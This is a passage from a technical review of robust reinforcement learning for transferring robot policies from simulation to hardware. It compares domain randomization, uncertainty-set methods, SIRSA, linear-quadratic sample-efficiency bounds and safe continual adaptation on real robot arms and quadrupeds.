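| Cart-pole | Pole length, 0.75 to 1.25 | Pole mass, 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Walker | Torso length, 0.1 to 0.5 | Contact friction, 0.4 to 1.0 |
| Quadruped | Torso density, 500 to 1,500 | Contact friction, 1.0 to 2.0 |

The three robots had five tasks between them. Each policy had to earn reward while breaking a safety limit in no more than 100 of 1,000 time steps. The limits applied to the cart's position, the walker's joint speeds and the quadruped's joint angles. For comparison, other policies trained on the middle half of the range used in the tests. The next table gives the share of test cases in which the policy stayed within the 100-step limit on violations, along with the average reward and safety cost relative to training without randomization.

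| Training | Safe cases | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tested property randomized | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Another property randomized | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Randomizing the tested property raised the share of safe cases by 25 percentage points, while randomizing another property raised it by only 4. On the cart-pole, randomizing the pole's mass led to more unsafe cases than no randomization.

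The pendulum shows how such harm can arise. Suppose the real motor responds with a delay of $\tau$ seconds that no simulator includes. The controller then reacts to an old angle, approximately $\theta - \tau\dot\theta$, and the torque becomes

$$u \approx -K\theta + K\tau\,\dot\theta - D\dot\theta.$$

The middle term cancels part of the damping, and the swings start to grow once $K\tau$ exceeds roughly $D$. With $D = 1$, a controller with $K = 11$ tolerates a delay of about 91 milliseconds on the nominal arm. Randomizing the arm's length reduces this tolerance, because the longest arm needs a gain above 11.8 and training therefore favours stiffer controllers. With $K = 20$ and the same damping, the controller tolerates only about 50 milliseconds.

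### What hardware failures reveal

Trials on a real robot measure the combined effect of all the simulator's errors, so it can be hard to tell which error caused a failure. The collision test in *GPUSimBench* avoided part of this problem by using measured sizes, masses and friction coefficients in the simulators.

The cause of failure is less clear in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025). A policy trained to grasp a five-centimetre box succeeded in 20 per cent of trials on a real KUKA robot arm. For the grasping task, the paper describes only one kind of randomization, noise of up to 5 per cent in the observations.

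The same policy also succeeded in only 20 per cent of trials in a simulator that the researchers had adjusted to resemble the real arm, by matching its joint stiffness and damping to recorded torques. An ordinary simulator with suitable settings could therefore reproduce the low success rate, which suggests that the training conditions caused the failures, rather than missing physics. The evidence is thin, though, because the results come from only five training runs. Every reported success rate is also a multiple of 20 per cent, so each may be based on as few as five grasps.

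### Perturbing the motion directly

If the designer doesn't know which property will differ, training can perturb the robot's motion without naming a cause. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues do this in the critic's target. When the simulator moves the robot from state $s$ to state $s'$, their method replaces the next state with

$$\tilde s' = s + (s' - s)(1 + \delta),$$

where $\delta$ is a separate percentage change for each coordinate. One network chooses changes that lower the estimated reward, and another chooses changes that raise the estimated safety cost. The changes average 2 per cent in size. The robot itself moves undisturbed during training, so the method can also use data from a real machine.

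Queeney and Benosman instead draw five random perturbations, averaging 10 per cent in size, which requires no learned adversary. They then take a weighted average of the resulting targets, with 46 per cent of the weight on the worst target and 6 per cent on the best.

In the tests described above, training with random perturbations kept 80 per cent of cases safe, and training with learned ones kept 87 per cent safe. They earned 8 and 6 per cent more reward, respectively, than training without perturbations. Training with an adversary that took over the robot's actions 10 per cent of the time kept 88 per cent of cases safe, but the average reward was 5 per cent below the baseline and there were many safety violations during training. Neither perturbation method used information about which property the tests would change.

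These perturbations cover a limited range of models. When the pendulum with $K = 11$ has a small tilt $\theta$ and no velocity, the nominal arm accelerates back towards upright at $1.2\,\theta$, while the 1.2-metre arm accelerates away from it at $0.53\,\theta$. Turning the first motion into the second requires a perturbation of $-144$ per cent in the velocity coordinate, but Queeney and colleagues limit each perturbation to 4 per cent. Multiplying the simulated change by $1 + \delta$ also can't produce motion in a coordinate that the simulator leaves unchanged. Some of the test models may therefore have been outside the training set, so the good results are partly evidence that cautious policies generalize.

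### Learning the list from data

Designers can replace some of their guesses with measurements of real machines. Mankowitz and colleagues give the example of a factory where robots doing the same job differ slightly because of wear and calibration. A designer can train one model on each robot's data to predict that robot's next state, then use these models as the finite uncertainty set for Robust MPO. The designer doesn't have to identify the physical property that makes the robots differ.

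They imitated this situation with simulated cart-poles of different lengths and simulated pendulums of different masses. For each length or mass, they trained a model on between 100 and one million recorded transitions, then ran Robust MPO with the learned models in place of the exact ones. With little data, the models were inaccurate and the policies did badly. With more data, the learned models produced better policies than the exact ones, especially on the more strongly altered test systems. With the largest datasets, the two performed alike.

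Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that small prediction errors spread the unfavourable next states over a region around the nominal one, which makes the policy more robust. If so, the errors widened an uncertainty set that had been too narrow. But the experiment doesn't show how to predict how much error will help, and a designer can't count on errors in the useful direction. The method also needs recordings from machines at least as unusual as the one that will use the policy, so recordings from a fleet of new robots can't provide a model of a badly worn one.

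### How wide the data say the set should be

With few data, the estimated model may be far from the real one, so the set should be wide. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, work out how the set should shrink as data accumulate. They run $N$ experiments on an unknown linear system and fit its $d$ unknown coefficients by least squares. The uncertainty set is an ellipsoid around the estimate $\hat\theta$,

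$$(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top N\hat F\,(\theta - \hat\theta) \le 16\left(d + \log\tfrac{2}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\hat F$ measures how much information one experiment gives about each coefficient. If $N$ is large enough, the ellipsoid contains the real system with probability at least $1-\delta$. Its width shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. The constants are generous: for a single unknown coefficient and 95 per cent confidence, the set is 4.4 times as wide as the usual confidence interval.

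They compare three ways of using the result. Certainty equivalence designs the best controller for $\hat\theta$ as if it were exact. Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over the ellipsoid. Their version of robust control minimizes the largest regret over the ellipsoid (minimax regret), where regret is the cost above the optimum for each system. They acknowledge that this is unusual, since robust control normally minimizes the worst-case cost.

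One example shows the danger of trusting a rough estimate. The true system is $x_{t+1} = 1.05\,x_t + u_t$ plus noise, with a high penalty on control effort. If the estimated coefficient is 1.01, the certainty-equivalent controller is $u_t = -0.0424\,x_t$. It multiplies the state by 1.0076 at every step, so the state grows without limit. If the designer instead uses an uncertainty set from 0.96 to 1.06, the best controller for the upper end is about $u_t = -0.124\,x_t$. This controller stabilizes every system in the set and multiplies the true system's state by 0.926 at every step.

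For large $N$, the bounds on excess cost shrink as $1/N$ for all three methods, but at different levels. Let $H$ measure how costly an error in each coefficient is, and let $F$ be the true information matrix. The leading terms are, up to constants,

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(HF^{-1})}{N} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{d\,\|HF^{-1}\|}{N}.$$

The term for certainty equivalence and domain randomization adds up the costs of errors in different directions, while the term for robust control treats every direction as if it were the costliest. The main experiment has three state variables and three inputs, which gives 18 coefficients, so the robust-control term can be 18 times as large as the other.

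Robust control has the advantage when there are few experiments. Its bound can start to apply at a smaller $N$ because the controller is chosen to work across the whole uncertainty set. Fujinami and colleagues could not prove the same benefit for domain randomization, since a controller with a low average cost might still perform badly on models close to the real system. In a test repeated 500 times, both methods needed fewer experiments than certainty equivalence to stabilize the system. Domain randomization then approached the optimum faster than robust control.

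The bound for domain randomization also includes a term proportional to the variance of the sampling distribution. If the randomization range is fixed, this term remains however much data the designer collects. Sampling from the shrinking ellipsoid makes it fall at the same $1/N$ rate as the estimation error.

This approach requires the designer to know the form of the equations in advance. Fujinami and colleagues assume the real system is linear and leave nonlinear systems to future work. The ellipsoid shrinks with more data even if that assumption is false. If the real motor has a delay that the equations omit, more experiments shrink the ellipsoid around the wrong model.

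### Sensitivity as a guide

The return may depend strongly on one parameter and hardly at all on another. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, use this to decide how far each parameter may vary. Their method differentiates the critic's estimate for the next state with respect to each parameter and scales these derivatives to form a vector $d$ of length 1. The set around the nominal parameters $\bar w$ is then

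$$\Big\{\bar w + \alpha v : \sum_i (v_i/d_i)^2 \le 1\Big\}.$$

The method allows parameter $i$ to change by up to $\alpha |d_i|$, so it guards most against changes in the parameters that matter most. It includes the effect of these changes as a penalty in the critic's target and needs only one nominal simulator during training.

In their example, a particle moves towards a target, and a separate friction factor scales its motion in each direction. At one position the best action is $(-0.8, -0.6)$, which gives $d = (0.8, 0.6)$. The set is therefore an ellipse that allows more variation in the horizontal factor than in the vertical one. A circle of radius $\alpha$ would allow more variation in both factors, so the gain comes from the ellipse's smaller size as well as its better shape.

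The Wasserstein method of Abdullah and colleagues would give the horizontal factor the narrower range, because changing it shifts the next state more. Each rule has a reason behind it, but neither accounts for how uncertain the friction factors are. The size of a parameter's effect on the return does not indicate how accurately the parameter is known.

The sensitivity-based set had the best average rank on all three tasks in the paper's main results, though its lead was small on the walker's standing task. On that task, a standard policy scored higher when joint damping changed, averaging 607 against 515. These scores average the return over a range of altered models, so they don't show how the policies perform on the worst one.

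Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, with 50 trials per policy. In the standing task, the robust policy performed as well on the real robot as in simulation, while the standard policy failed to make the robot stand up. In the walking task, the standard policy hardly moved the robot's legs. The robust policy moved all four, but it still did much worse than in simulation. The real robot's position and velocity estimates were noisy and delayed, and its physical parameters differed from the simulated ones. An uncertainty set built around the simulator's next-state predictions doesn't directly represent errors in what the controller observes.

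### Narrowing the set during an episode

A policy can start with a wide set and narrow it as it learns about the robot. Xie and colleagues do this with System Identification and Risk-Sensitive Adaptation (SIRSA). At the start of an episode, SIRSA receives an initial set, given by a centre and a width for each uncertain parameter. Several networks then estimate the parameters from recent states, actions and rewards. The average of their estimates becomes the new centre, and the spread becomes the new width. SIRSA repeats this at every step and gives the current set to the policy.

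To train the policy, the algorithm draws parameter values from the current set and uses the critic to estimate the return under each. It then adjusts the policy to raise the average of the lowest fraction of these estimates, as in EPOpt. The policy can therefore rely on the parameters it has identified and act cautiously about the rest. In peg insertion, a few movements reveal how strongly the arm responds to commands, but the robot can't learn the peg's size within a single attempt.

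SIRSA's lowest returns, 4,146 on the half-cheetah and 83.4 in peg insertion, were higher than those of all four methods in the earlier table. A simpler method that averaged the actions for five guesses at the parameters came fairly close on the half-cheetah, with 3,988. Its lowest return in peg insertion was only 45.2, probably because the average of actions meant for different boxes leads to none of them.

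Xie and colleagues also tested the half-cheetah with initial sets that excluded the real parameters. SIRSA's performance fell more slowly than that of methods that kept the initial set, because SIRSA's estimates could move outside that set. But the networks' estimates may also agree and be wrong, in which case the new set is narrow and excludes the real robot. The policy that recognized only $a = -1.1$ and $a = 1.1$ had a similar problem. During training, SIRSA needs a list of the parameters that may vary and their true values, which a simulator can supply. It can't represent a difference that isn't on the list.

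Xie and colleagues define the objective as minimizing the largest regret over models that the policy can't tell apart, but their method, SIRSA, trains the policy on cases where its return is low. A model on which no policy can do well can therefore still distort training if it is in the current set. Narrowing the set helps only if the robot's recent motion rules that model out.

### Adapting after deployment

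Josifovski and colleagues let the policy keep learning on the real robot. They first train it in a randomized simulator, along with a second critic that estimates safety costs. They then measure how strongly the policy's actions depend on each network weight. During further training on the real arm, they add the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\rho_i - \tilde\rho_i)^2$$

to the training loss, where $\rho_i$ is a weight's current value, $\tilde\rho_i$ its value after simulation and $F_i$ its measured importance. Important weights stay close to their old values, while others can change to suit the real arm.

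In the main experiment, the policy moved two joints of the arm towards four targets in turn. When it adapted to increase reward alone, it learned to speed up, overshoot the target and run into the joint limits. Adding the safety critic prevented this, but without the penalty on weight changes, the policy became too specialized to the current target and did worse on the others. Only the version with both safeguards had better total performance across all four targets than the original policy.

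This task shows that including the real system in the set may not be enough if training rarely samples models like it. Joint stiffness and damping each ranged from 10 to 1,000 in training, but the values that best matched the real arm were a stiffness of 10 and a damping of 20. If the training values were uniformly distributed, only about one simulated arm in 100 had a damping of 20 or less.

In the grasping task, adaptation raised the success rate on the real arm from 20 to 60 per cent and reduced the average collision cost to zero. It used 100 episodes of up to 20 seconds, or at most 33 minutes of motion, with the box in one position. The robot must measure its reward and safety violations during those episodes and survive a few mistakes. Josifovski and colleagues assume that any later change in the robot stays within the ranges used in simulation, and their method can't yet detect a change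 that goes beyond them.
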